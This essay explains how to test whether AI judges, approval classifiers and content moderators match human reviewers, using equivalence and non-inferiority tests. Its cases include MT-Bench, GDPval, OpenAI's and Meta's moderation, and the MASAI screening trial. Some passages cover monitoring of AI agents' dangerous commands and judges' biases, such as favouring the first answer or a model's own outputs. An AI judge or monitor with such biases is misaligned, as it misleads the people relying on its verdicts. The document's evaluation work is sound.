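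The test also needs enough cases per person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated ten pairs each, so the separate t-tests were too weak to be informative. The researchers instead relied on the model's proportion from step 2, pooled across annotators. That proportion means little unless it is compared with the human one, because frequent ties can push both close to 100%.

### Three annotators and 50 cases

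*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) used the test to justify two automated judges in a study of how to describe in words what makes a single neuron in a language model respond. One judge read a passage that had activated a neuron and chose which of five descriptions explained the response. The other chose the better of two descriptions. For each task, three graduate students labelled 50 cases, with epsilon set at 0.15. The first judge beat two of the three students, and the second beat all three. The paper concludes that the judges "can reliably substitute for human annotation" in these settings.

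The average proportions were 89.7% for the second judge and 88.5% for the students, so judge and student tied on about 78% of cases. Each comparison therefore depends on about 11 cases where one of them did better. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 points in the student's favour to 14 points in the judge's.

A test this small can support the modest claim that the judge is not much worse than a third graduate student at choosing what two others would choose. That may be enough for the researchers, who use the judge to compare methods over thousands of verdicts. Scattered errors will have little effect on that comparison unless they favour one method.

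Fifty cases are far too few to support a claim about serious but uncommon errors. A type of case that makes up 1% of the work has a 61% chance of not appearing in the sample. A judge that makes no serious errors in 50 cases could still make one in every 17 cases.

Omar and colleagues, who include all three creators of the original test, have examined how many cases are needed to decide whether a model can replace human raters. Their version doesn't require the same people to label every case. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each case, replaces one with the model's, and checks how far alpha falls. The model passes if the data rule out a fall of more than a tenth of the humans' own disagreement (one minus alpha). In simulations with known right answers, 88% of the models that were more accurate than the humans passed with 100 cases, and 98% passed with 200. Fewer than 5% of the less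 accurate models passed.

On real data, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset. The number rises to 95 if each judge uses whichever prompting method did best, though this again means choosing after seeing the results. One dataset, of small photographs, came with separate correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as people on this dataset, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that agreement can track accuracy, at least where most people can see the right answer. It is weaker evidence about tasks on which people and models make the same mistakes, because no test based only on human labels can detect those mistakes.

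### Items with several defensible answers

People can reasonably disagree about a rating. Suppose 60% would call a joke harmless and 40% would call it insulting. Two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A judge that calls every such joke harmless agrees with a random person 60% of the time, while a judge that reproduces the split, answering "harmless" 60% of the time, agrees only 52% of the time. The judge that ignores the minority view therefore gets the higher agreement rate.

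The replacement tests also favor judges that agree with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that in their test the ideal judge for categories always returns the majority vote. Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group of annotators, with a different set of correct answers for each group. A model that followed the large group usually passed, while one that followed the small group rarely did when the large group dominated.

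Whether this matters depends on what the labels are for. A developer who needs one label per case may be content with the majority label. In moderation, though, the person who spots an insult is often a lone annotator from the group it targets, and Calderon and colleagues suggest giving such votes more weight. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group, or failing any model that makes the panel much more uniform. *Observational Equivalence* also checks whether the texts that divide people divide the models.

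None of these methods can distinguish a reasonable minority view from a careless answer. That requires raters to say which answers they would accept as well as which one they prefer. Guerdan and colleagues encountered this problem with reader comments, where the best choice of judge depended on how many raters would also have accepted the label "toxic".

When people hardly agree with each other, passing the test is very weak evidence that a model matches them. In the simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha dropped below 0.1, because the test's allowance grows with human disagreement. They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Seven of their 20 datasets don't clearly meet that condition, and in most of those seven, people were asked which of two generated outputs they preferred.

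### Steady judges and good averages

A judge that gives the same score each time may be repeating the same mistake. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two small language models score 300 chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34. Llama's scores were also too high by 23 points on average.

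The two models correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than either did with people, so a second automated judge would have been a poor check on the first. These were weak judges, and a very small, old model had written all the answers, so the correlations don't carry over to current systems. The human raters also agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation with each other of 0.97, compared with 0.41 to 0.77 in the four sets of numerical ratings that Calderon and colleagues used. These limitations don't affect the logical point that repeating a judgment measures how much it varies and can't reveal an error that recurs every time.

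Averages can also hide errors when scores that are too high on some cases cancel out scores that are too low on others. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models write one-sentence interpretations of remarks by and to mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 interpretations, and trained people rated 60 of them. The judge and the people ranked the five models in a roughly similar order (a rank correlation of 0.60) and put the same two at the bottom. The researchers suggest using such a judge to eliminate weak models before people compare the rest. The evidence for even this use is thin, because two random rankings of five models would share the same bottom two 10% of the time.

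The judge did much worse on single interpretations. Its coherence scores were useless for telling them apart, since 59 of the 60 received full marks. Its faithfulness scores varied more, but it gave high scores to the wrong interpretations. One speaker had said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this 4.89 out of 5. The judge gave it 2, on the grounds that the speaker had not explicitly said so. A model also inferred extensive experience as an educator from another teacher's "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay". People gave that 2.22, and the judge gave it 5. A researcher who used the judge to filter interpretations would have thrown out the first and kept the second.

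## How small must a difference be to count as a match?

Two reviewers almost never get identical scores, so anyone who claims a match is treating some difference as too small to matter. A non-significant result on an ordinary significance test doesn't show that the difference is that small, because a small study will usually fail to detect even a large one. Many researchers still report that human and machine perform equally well if luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one more than 5% of the time (p > 0.05).

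Suppose people miss 20% of dangerous commands and a classifier misses 30%. If a company tests each on a separate random sample of 50 dangerous commands, the difference will be statistically significant only about 21% of the time. The rest of the time, the company could report "no significant difference" even though the classifier misses one and a half times as many dangerous commands as people do. To detect the difference 80% of the time, the company would need to test each on about 300 commands. If "no significant difference" counts as a match, a smaller test makes it easier to claim a match when the classifier is worse.

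### Fifteen tests of one judge

Menschikov, Iskornev and colleagues (2026) made this mistake in *PersonalAI 2.0* when they checked a model judge. Their system answers questions by searching a network of stored facts, and a small language model, Qwen2.5 7B, marked each answer right or wrong. Human annotators also marked some of these answers, in 15 sets of 100.

For each set, Menschikov and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores the answers on which the judge and people agree. It checks whether the disagreements split evenly between answers only the judge accepted and answers only the people accepted. In 14 of the 15 sets, p was above 0.05. The researchers took this as validation of the judge and wrote that, for one system, the judge gave "statistically equivalent evaluations" to those of people.

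In ten of the sets, the judge and people disagreed at most five times each, too few for the test to find a significant difference. Even if all five disagreements went the same way, p would be 2 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or 0.0625. The one set with a significant difference had six disagreements, and the judge was stricter in all of them. Across all 15 sets, the judge was stricter in 54 of the 69 disagreements. If strictness and leniency were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 times. The disagreements may not be fully independent, since several systems answered questions from the same collections, but chance is still a poor explanation for the split.

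Menschikov and colleagues noticed that the judge was slightly strict, and they argue that this makes their reported scores conservative. The judge may well be good enough for their purpose, because it agreed with people on about 95% of answers and its accuracy figures were only 2.6 points too low on average. The 14 high p-values add almost nothing to this evidence.

The same paper also describes the system's accuracy as comparable to that of a rival, HippoRAG 2, on two collections of questions where p was above 0.05. On the collection of 1,000 questions, the systems tied, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 points in each direction. On the collection of 500, the new system was 3.4 points behind, with an interval from 0.2 points ahead to 7.0 points behind. The data show that the systems are close on the first collection, but the new system could be substantially less accurate on the second.

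### Equivalence and non-inferiority

To show that a difference is small, researchers have to define "small" by setting a margin and then rule out anything larger. An equivalence test checks whether the difference lies within that margin in both directions. A non-inferiority test checks only whether the automated reviewer is worse by more than the margin, so a reviewer that is much better also passes.

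The choice between equivalence and non-inferiority depends on the job. If a model judge estimates how often a chatbot is toxic, an overestimate is as wrong as an underestimate, so equivalence is the right standard. If a classifier blocks dangerous commands, it is fine for it to miss fewer than people do, so non-inferiority is enough. The developer should test false alarms in the same way. Omar and colleagues chose non-inferiority for their test of model annotators partly because an equivalence test can reject a model for increasing the raters' agreement.

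The usual equivalence test is called TOST, short for two one-sided tests. Let d be the classifier's true miss rate minus the human miss rate, and let Δ be the margin. TOST starts from two hypotheses that would each make the claim false:

- The classifier's miss rate is higher by at least the margin (d ≥ Δ).
- The classifier's miss rate is lower by at least the margin (d ≤ −Δ).

The researchers then measure the difference, d̂, and estimate its standard error, SE, which describes how far d̂ would typically vary from sample to sample. They can claim equivalence if both of these conditions hold:

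(d̂ − Δ) / SE < −1.645

(d̂ + Δ) / SE > 1.645

The number 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the risk of wrongly rejecting either hypothesis. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the same formulas for checking whether a model's simulated survey answers produce the same effect as real people's answers. A non-inferiority claim about miss rates requires only the first condition. *Equivalence Tests*, a widely used primer by Lakens (2017), describes this as setting one of the two bounds at infinity.

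A confidence interval gives the same result as TOST and is easier to read. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain that two reviewers pass TOST at the 5% level exactly when the 90% interval for the difference, d̂ ± 1.645 × SE, lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end.

### The same gap at three sample sizes

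Suppose a company sets a margin of three percentage points. It tests people and a classifier on separate random samples of dangerous commands, and finds that people miss 10% and the classifier misses 11%.

| Commands per reviewer | People miss | Classifier misses | Ordinary significance test | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 22 | p = 0.74 | −4.0 to 6.0 points | Not shown |
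| 2,000 | 200 | 220 | p = 0.30 | −0.6 to 2.6 points | Yes |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,200 | p = 0.001 | 0.5 to 1.5 points | Yes |

For two separate samples of n commands each, with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n. With 200 commands per sample, the standard error is 3.07 points, so the two TOST figures are (1 − 3) / 3.07 = −0.65 and (1 + 3) / 3.07 = 1.31, and both conditions fail. With 2,000 commands per sample, the standard error falls to 0.97 points, the figures become −2.06 and 4.13, and both conditions hold.

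The ordinary test finds no significant difference at either of these sizes, so it can't distinguish a good demonstration of equivalence from a useless one. With 20,000 commands, it finds a significant difference even though the reviewers are equivalent within the margin. Both results are correct because the classifier is slightly worse, by an amount the company had already decided to accept.

Testing both reviewers on the same commands usually gives a narrower interval. If the people and the classifier reviewed the same 200 commands and had 12 misses in common, the interval would run from −2.5 to 4.5 points, which is still too wide to pass. If the two were equally good, a non-inferiority test with separate samples would need about 1,240 dangerous commands per reviewer for an 80% chance of passing. Halving the margin would quadruple that number. Rare kinds of danger raise further sample-size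 problems.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) follows the correct procedure. Annotators compared 250 pairs of answers on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal quality. None of the eight average ratings differed significantly from 3, but the researchers state that this alone isn't evidence of equivalence. They then used TOST with a margin of 0.3 points set in advance, and all eight averages passed.

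Menschikov and colleagues could have made a similar case for their judge. If the 1,500 answers were independent, the 90% interval for its excess strictness would run from about 1.7 to 3.5 points, which is within a five-point margin. Lee and colleagues found an even split between summarisers trained on human labels and those trained on AI labels, but this result also needs an interval and a margin before it can count as a match.

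### Who should set the margin?

*baymedr*, which introduces software for these tests, says the choice of margin "is not a statistical question" and assigns it to experts in the field or to regulators. Tomek and colleagues report the standard rule in drug testing, which counts two versions of a drug as equivalent when the 90% interval for the ratio between them lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Researchers who test model judges have mostly chosen their own margins.

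A developer has an interest in a generous margin because it gets the savings from automation, while its users may suffer from the extra misses. The people who would be harmed, or someone accountable to them, should therefore have a say in setting the margin. Tomek and colleagues accept that experts will disagree about the right figure, but want researchers to publish and justify the one they use so that others can challenge it.

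Converting the margin into extra misses helps show how much harm it allows. Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000 dangerous commands a month. A margin of three percentage points would let up to 30 more of them through. If each one deleted files that someone could restore in ten minutes, repairing the damage would take up to five hours a month, which the savings on review might easily outweigh. No plausible saving would justify the margin if each command leaked customers' medical records instead. A company whose agents can do both needs a separate margin for each kind of harm, because under a single margin, fewer deleted files could offset more leaked records.

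The right margin also depends on the human miss rate. Three extra percentage points raise a 10% miss rate by less than a third but quadruple a 1% miss rate. When people miss very little, a relative margin, such as "no more than 20% higher", is usually safer.

When human reviewers miss a lot, even a program that catches nothing can fall within the margin. In Anthropic's test of its approval classifier, the human testers caught only 13.6% of the planted commands. With a margin of 15 points, a program that approved everything would have counted as non-inferior to them. The margin must therefore be much smaller than the benefit of human review over no review.

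Small losses can also add up over repeated replacements. If a company compares each new classifier only with the previous one, and allows the miss rate to rise by three points each time, five updates could raise it by 15 points even though each one passed the comparison. Comparing every version with the original human baseline avoids this.

### A model hidden among human raters

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* bases its margin on how much groups of people differ. The researchers divided the human raters into two groups, measured Krippendorff's alpha within each, and used a fraction of the gap between the two alphas as the margin. They then replaced the members of one group with GPT-4o mini, one at a time, and used TOST to check whether the group's alpha stayed the same to within that margin. As a control, they also replaced people with random labels.

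They used 100 MovieLens films that people had rated from 1 to 5, and 100 PolitiFact political statements that people had rated for truthfulness on a three-level scale.

| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Raters in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha with people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model replacing one person | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels replacing one person | 0.164 | 0.090 |
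| Margin (average ± standard deviation over ten runs) | 0.025 ± 0.014 | 0.034 ± 0.030 |
| Larger TOST p-value, model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Larger TOST p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The result depends on the larger of the two p-values, so the model passed on MovieLens and failed on PolitiFact. Yet the model changed alpha by only 0.002 on PolitiFact, far less than the average margin. The researchers attribute the failure to small margins and high variability. The margin varied greatly. In a run where the two human groups happened to have nearly the same alpha, it would have been close to zero, and almost nothing could have passed.

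The researchers then treat the PolitiFact result as a sign that the model can't replace people at fact-checking. Failing an equivalence test doesn't show a difference, so this is the reverse of the usual mistake, which is to infer equivalence from a failure to find a difference. The distribution of labels gives them some separate evidence, since the model favoured the middle category and tended to avoid "true" and "false". But the alphas don't show that this pattern reduced agreement.

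The control reveals a more serious problem, because random labels came closer to passing than the model did on PolitiFact (p = 0.092 against 0.155). Replacing one rater in 43 changes only about one label in 43, so even a useless replacement hardly affects alpha. Omar and colleagues' test corrects for this by making the margin inversely proportional to the size of the panel. If it allows a panel of three 10% more disagreement, it would give the 43 PolitiFact raters a margin of about 0.006 in alpha. Random labels lowered alpha by 0.008, so they would fall outside that margin.

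The pass on MovieLens is also weaker than p = 0.004 suggests. To estimate how much alpha varies, the researchers bootstrapped the 100 films, repeatedly drawing random samples from them. They then used the number of draws, 300, as the sample size in the TOST formula, so more draws produce a smaller standard error even when the data stay the same. Omar and colleagues avoid this by using the spread of the bootstrap results directly, which doesn't keep shrinking as the number of draws grows.

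### How the MASAI trial tested for a match

Medical researchers use the same logic when they test whether a cheaper or simpler procedure can replace an established one, as in MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on women who came for routine screening at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. After each scan was taken, the hospital's image system randomly assigned it to standard or AI-supported reading. Neither the women nor the staff who took the scans knew which group a woman was in, though the radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans they would read, which kept the better readers from being concentrated in one group.

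In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 got the standard two readings, and one radiologist read the rest. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to view only after finishing their own reading. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, with at least two years of follow-up. The protocol allowed the rate in the AI group to be up to 20% higher than in the standard group. Interval cancers are rare, so the researchers calculated that they needed 100,000 women to test this.

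*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard group, or about 82 and 93 women. The ratio between the rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

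The result doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The ordinary test for a difference gave p = 0.41, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also notes that the 12% reduction was not significant. The high p-value doesn't establish non-inferiority either. A trial a tenth of the size could have produced the same ratio and an even higher p-value, with a confidence interval far too wide to exclude a 20% increase.

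Gommers and colleagues also found that screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, while specificity was 98.5% in both. Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening (338 against 262) rather than from fewer appearing later. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues think the benefit is real because most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and because they found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers.

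### What a developer could copy

A company could run a similar trial by randomly assigning coding sessions to human or automated approval. It would set its margins in advance, then measure the damage and count the harmless actions blocked in each group.

A company's trial could also handle breakdowns as MASAI did. The software failed to process 342 scans in the AI group, and radiologists read them in the standard way, but the researchers still counted them as part of that group. This measures the procedure as people actually use it. But mixing the two procedures makes the groups look more alike, which helps a new reviewer pass a non-inferiority test. In MASAI the failures affected only 0.6% of the group. If a quarter of the users in a company's trial switched the automated reviewer off, a pass would be much weaker evidence of a match.

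Other parts of the trial are harder to reproduce. The researchers could find cancers through a regional registry and confirm them with tissue samples, but no registry records every leaked password. Women's cancers are also largely independent of one another, while a single blind spot in a classifier can let the same dangerous command through in thousands of sessions. The standard-error formula above would count those sessions as independent and give an interval that is much too narrow. A company should sample many different users, projects and kinds of danger, and calculate the interval from the variation between them.

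Software also changes faster than a long trial can follow. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* finds that version 2.1 gives the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening detects, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but both give it to about 45% of interval cancers. The score determines whether one or two radiologists read a scan, so a hospital that upgrades also changes the procedure that the trial tested. Developers may replace an approval classifier several times in two years, which is how long MASAI waited for interval cancers. But they also have far more cases and can often see the damage within hours, so they could repeat a shorter trial for each major version.

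## How have makers of automated graders and moderators backed their claims?

A randomised trial like MASAI is expensive, and makers of automated graders and moderators usually publish a simpler comparison with people in a paper or blog post. Some claim only that the machine is a useful substitute, which can be true even if it is somewhat worse than people, as long as it is much cheaper. Others claim that it is at least as good as people, which needs stronger evidence.

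### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early claim that an automated grader matches human graders, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They concluded that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. In one, the chatbot has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed with the order. They also tried a method that took less computation, in which GPT-4 scored each answer on its own and the higher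 score won.

| Agreement between | First question, with ties | First question, without ties | Follow-up, with ties | Follow-up, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 comparing pairs and a person | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 scoring single answers and a person | 60% | 85% | 59% | 84% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |

The claim of more than 80% agreement depends on leaving out ties. For the first question, this removes 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4's pairwise choices and people's. Many of these were probably difficult, because a judge is most likely to call a tie, or switch its choice when the answers are reordered, if the answers are close in quality.

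Leaving out ties can make an unreliable judge look good. When Zheng and colleagues tested judges on pairs of very similar answers, Anthropic's Claude-v1 picked whichever answer came first 75% of the time. They also compared the judges' choices with 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. With ties left out, Claude-v1 agreed with these users 84% of the time, close to GPT-4's 87%. With ties included, agreement was 53% for Claude-v1 and 64% for GPT-4.

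GPT-4's pairwise choices still compare well with the human figure when ties are included, scoring three points higher on the first question and one point lower on the follow-up. The researchers set no non-inferiority margin. If the votes were independent, the 90% interval for the follow-up would run from 4.6 points behind to 2.6 points ahead, which would pass a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin. The true interval is wider because the same people and questions appear many times.

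Scoring answers one at a time did worse than pairwise comparison. With ties included, its agreement with people on follow-up questions was eight points lower than people's agreement with each other, so it would have failed the same test. This matters because the researchers calculated each chatbot's MT-Bench score from single-answer scores, not pairwise choices. However, much of the gap may come from extra ties, which do little harm in an average of 160 scores.

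The agreement rate also depended on which chatbots were compared. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of untied votes when two chatbots were similarly strong, and on nearly 100% when one was far better. The six chatbots included LLaMA-13B, a language model that hadn't been trained to chat, and it lost most of its comparisons. A developer choosing between two good chatbots can therefore expect agreement closer to 70% than to 85%. People probably agree with each other less on those pairs too, so the lower figure isn't evidence that GPT-4 does worse than people.

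When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers sometimes showed them its reasoning. They judged it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have caught careless mistakes, or people may have been swayed by a fluent argument. Showing some of them an equally fluent argument for the opposite verdict would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Zheng and colleagues deserve credit for trying to make their judges fail. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. In another test, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a maths question in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve on its own. Having it solve each problem first, then including that solution in the grading prompt,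 cut the failures to three.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" largely neglects safety, a limitation stated in the paper. Its evidence supports using GPT-4 in place of a graduate student to choose the more helpful of two answers, but it can't show that GPT-4 would notice a harmful one. Tiwari points out that it also doesn't establish whether smaller models, which people run on their own computers, are as reliable.

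### GPT-4 against two kinds of moderator

Two months later, OpenAI made a more modest claim about moderation, the job of deciding whether a post breaks a platform's rules. *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) promises more consistent labels, policy changes in hours instead of months, and less distress for people who would otherwise read harmful material all day. GPT-4 could deliver all three without being as accurate as a good moderator.

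OpenAI compared GPT-4 with both lightly trained and well-trained moderators. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reports that GPT-4 performed about as well as the lightly trained group, and that the well-trained group beat it in every area tested, often by a small amount. Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* also reports that experienced moderators did better than GPT-4, but it reports that GPT-4 outperformed those with light training. Both accounts support the claim that GPT-4 is a useful substitute, but not that it could replace well-trained moderators without some loss of quality.

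Comparing the system with both briefly trained and experienced moderators makes the result much more informative. A platform that relies on people with a day's training might lose nothing by switching to automation, while one with an experienced team can see that it would. But the text of OpenAI's post doesn't include the number of moderators or how many items they judged, so readers can't tell how much of any gap might be due to chance.

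The method also makes it easy to break the rule about held-out ratings. Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same set without access to their labels. The experts review the disagreements, ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, clarify the policy and repeat the process until they are satisfied. This is a sensible way to find ambiguous rules, but the examples no longer count as held out once they have been used to revise the policy. A fair test needs new posts, and the human moderators should label them under the same revised policy as GPT-4.

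OpenAI warned that training might have given the model undesired biases, and recommended that people monitor its decisions and handle complex cases. It did not publish a test for those biases with the post.

### GDPval's grader and the missing five points

OpenAI again described an automated reviewer as useful but worse than people, this time in much more detail. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) is a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, with tasks taken from experts' own jobs. An expert in the occupation grades a model's work by comparing it with a human professional's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes 109 minutes on average and costs about $86. Few outside researchers could afford thousands of these, so OpenAI also released a free automated grader for the 220 public tasks.

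The researchers gave a verdict of 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. If H is an expert's verdict and A is the automated grader's, their agreement on that comparison is

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

When one grader calls a tie and another picks a winner, the pair earns half a point for agreement. On average, the automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The human figures rest on many grades. For the main results, three experts graded each of three attempts by each model at each task, for a total of nearly 14,000 comparisons across seven models.

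Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as "only 5% below" the experts. A coin toss would score 50% on this measure of agreement. The experts scored 20.8 points more than that and the grader 15.7 points more, so the grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

Even 50% may be too low a baseline for judging the grader's agreement with experts. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the human professional's in only 12.5% of comparisons, so a grader that always chose the human's work could agree with them in up to 87.5%. The researchers considered chance-corrected measures such as kappa less suitable because their verdicts are ordered, but weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha can account for that order.

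The grader, which is based on GPT-5, also agreed less with experts when it judged work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this result to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. Such a bias could do more harm than the five-point gap, because it would distort every comparison between OpenAI and its rivals.

The agreement figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often couldn't grade them or was less likely to grade them reliably. Some required internet access, and three involved programming languages it couldn't run. The exclusions make little difference to average agreement, which would have fallen only to about 64.8% even if the grader had done no better than a coin toss on those 12 tasks. But they matter to someone who wants to grade software work, because some of the excluded tasks are of that kind.

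The published agreement figures also don't separate out serious errors. The researchers asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work that had lost to the human's, and the experts judged about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis. A grader could miss all of these cases and still agree with experts on most comparisons.

Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not consider the automated grader "a full substitute" for them. Their evidence supports that claim, but relying on the grader to rank OpenAI's models against a competitor's goes beyond it.

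### Meta's claim to beat its reviewers

Meta made the strongest claim of the four and published the least evidence for it. In March 2026, it announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of the work of enforcing the rules on Facebook and Instagram. *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) reports that in early tests the systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and cut the error rate by more than 60%.

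Both numbers are impressive if people and the AI reviewed the same posts, because the review teams must then have missed at least half the violations. But Meta does not give the number of reviewers or posts, or say whether the posts were the same for both. Suppose people check 10,000 posts containing 100 violations and catch 80, while the AI checks 30,000 posts containing 300 violations and catches 160. The AI catches twice as many violations but misses 47% of those in its posts, compared with 20% for people. Users might still be better off because the AI checks more posts, but that would be an argument for wider coverage, not evidence that the AI judges better.

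The "rate of mistakes" is also ambiguous. It could mean the share of harmless posts that the AI removes, the share of its removals that are wrong, or the share of all its decisions that are wrong. Meta doesn't define the term or explain who decided what counted as a mistake.

Meta also reports some results that don't depend on reviewers' verdicts. It says the AI helped cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%, and that one system reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. These results are closer to what users care about than an agreement rate is. But other changes could have contributed to the fall in reports, and Meta mentions no comparison group that kept the old system.

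Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that before a system makes real decisions, Meta compares it with the company's "most experienced reviewers", requires it to meet accuracy benchmarks, and confirms that it consistently beats current methods. This would be a demanding standard, but Meta publishes neither the benchmarks nor the results of the comparison. Beating current methods is a different test from matching the most experienced reviewers, because current methods include outside contractors and older software.

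By November, Meta was giving much smaller figures. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes a company statement to the *Guardian* that the systems on average make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. The March figures came from a single policy area, so they don't contradict the later ones, but they would have badly misled readers who took them as typical.

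An average can also hide areas where the AI is worse. If Meta had averaged two policy areas equally, and mistakes had fallen by 60% in one, an average fall of 13% would mean a 34% rise in the other. Without the human miss rate, readers can't tell whether "10% more violations" means, for example, a rise from 80% caught to 88% or from 20% to 22%.

### Which comparisons each maker published

| | MT-Bench judge | GPT-4 moderation | GDPval grader | Meta's moderation AI |
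|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | As good as people | Useful, but worse than well-trained people | Useful, but worse than experts | Better than people |
| **Human baseline** | 58 people, mostly graduate students | Lightly trained and well-trained moderators | Experts in each occupation | Review teams |
| **Held-out ratings** | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Margin set in advance** | No | No | No | No |
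| **Subgroups** | By pair of chatbots | By policy area | By model graded | One policy area, then an average |
| **Rare failures** | No | No | Experts rated severity, but not the grader's ability to spot it | No |
| **Adversarial probes** | Yes | No | No | No |

The lack of a margin matters less for GDPval, which reports that its grader is worse and by how much. Meta wouldn't need a margin either if it could show that its systems were clearly better, but it would need to publish intervals around its figures to do so. A margin would have mattered most for Zheng and colleagues, the only ones who claimed equality. None of the four used the Alternative Annotator Test, which appeared only in 2025.

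It is unclear whether either system was tested on ratings held out from its training, though for different reasons. Patwardhan and colleagues write that they trained their grader to compare work in the style of experts, but don't specify which expert grades, if any, they used. For Meta, heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* relays a *Financial Times* report that the company's models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. That is fine if Meta tests the models on other cases. According to the same report, staff were told to switch from Google's Gemini to Meta's own model, Muse Spark. If the March results came from the earlier model, Meta would need to repeat the tests with the new one.

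### Evidence from after Meta's switch

Meta expanded the systems quickly. In March, it described a transition over "the next few years". In June, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI already did about half of the company's content review. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) adds that Meta aimed to pass 90% by the end of the year. That target covers the review workload for specific content formats, so Hutchinson's headline about 90% of staff overstates it.

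*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to more AI. Meta had promised in March that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. The report and the promise could both be true if many users never reach that final decision. Dupré relays complaints from Meta employees that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay up. Meta's announcement had emphasised that the AI covers languages spoken by 98% of people online, but coverage doesn't show how well the AI judges posts in those languages.

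These complaints show that the systems make mistakes, but they don't show that the systems make more mistakes than people did. Human moderators also remove harmless posts. Employees whose teams are shrinking have reasons to dislike the change, but they also see cases that outsiders don't. Meta would have to publish error rates by language for both people and AI to settle the matter.

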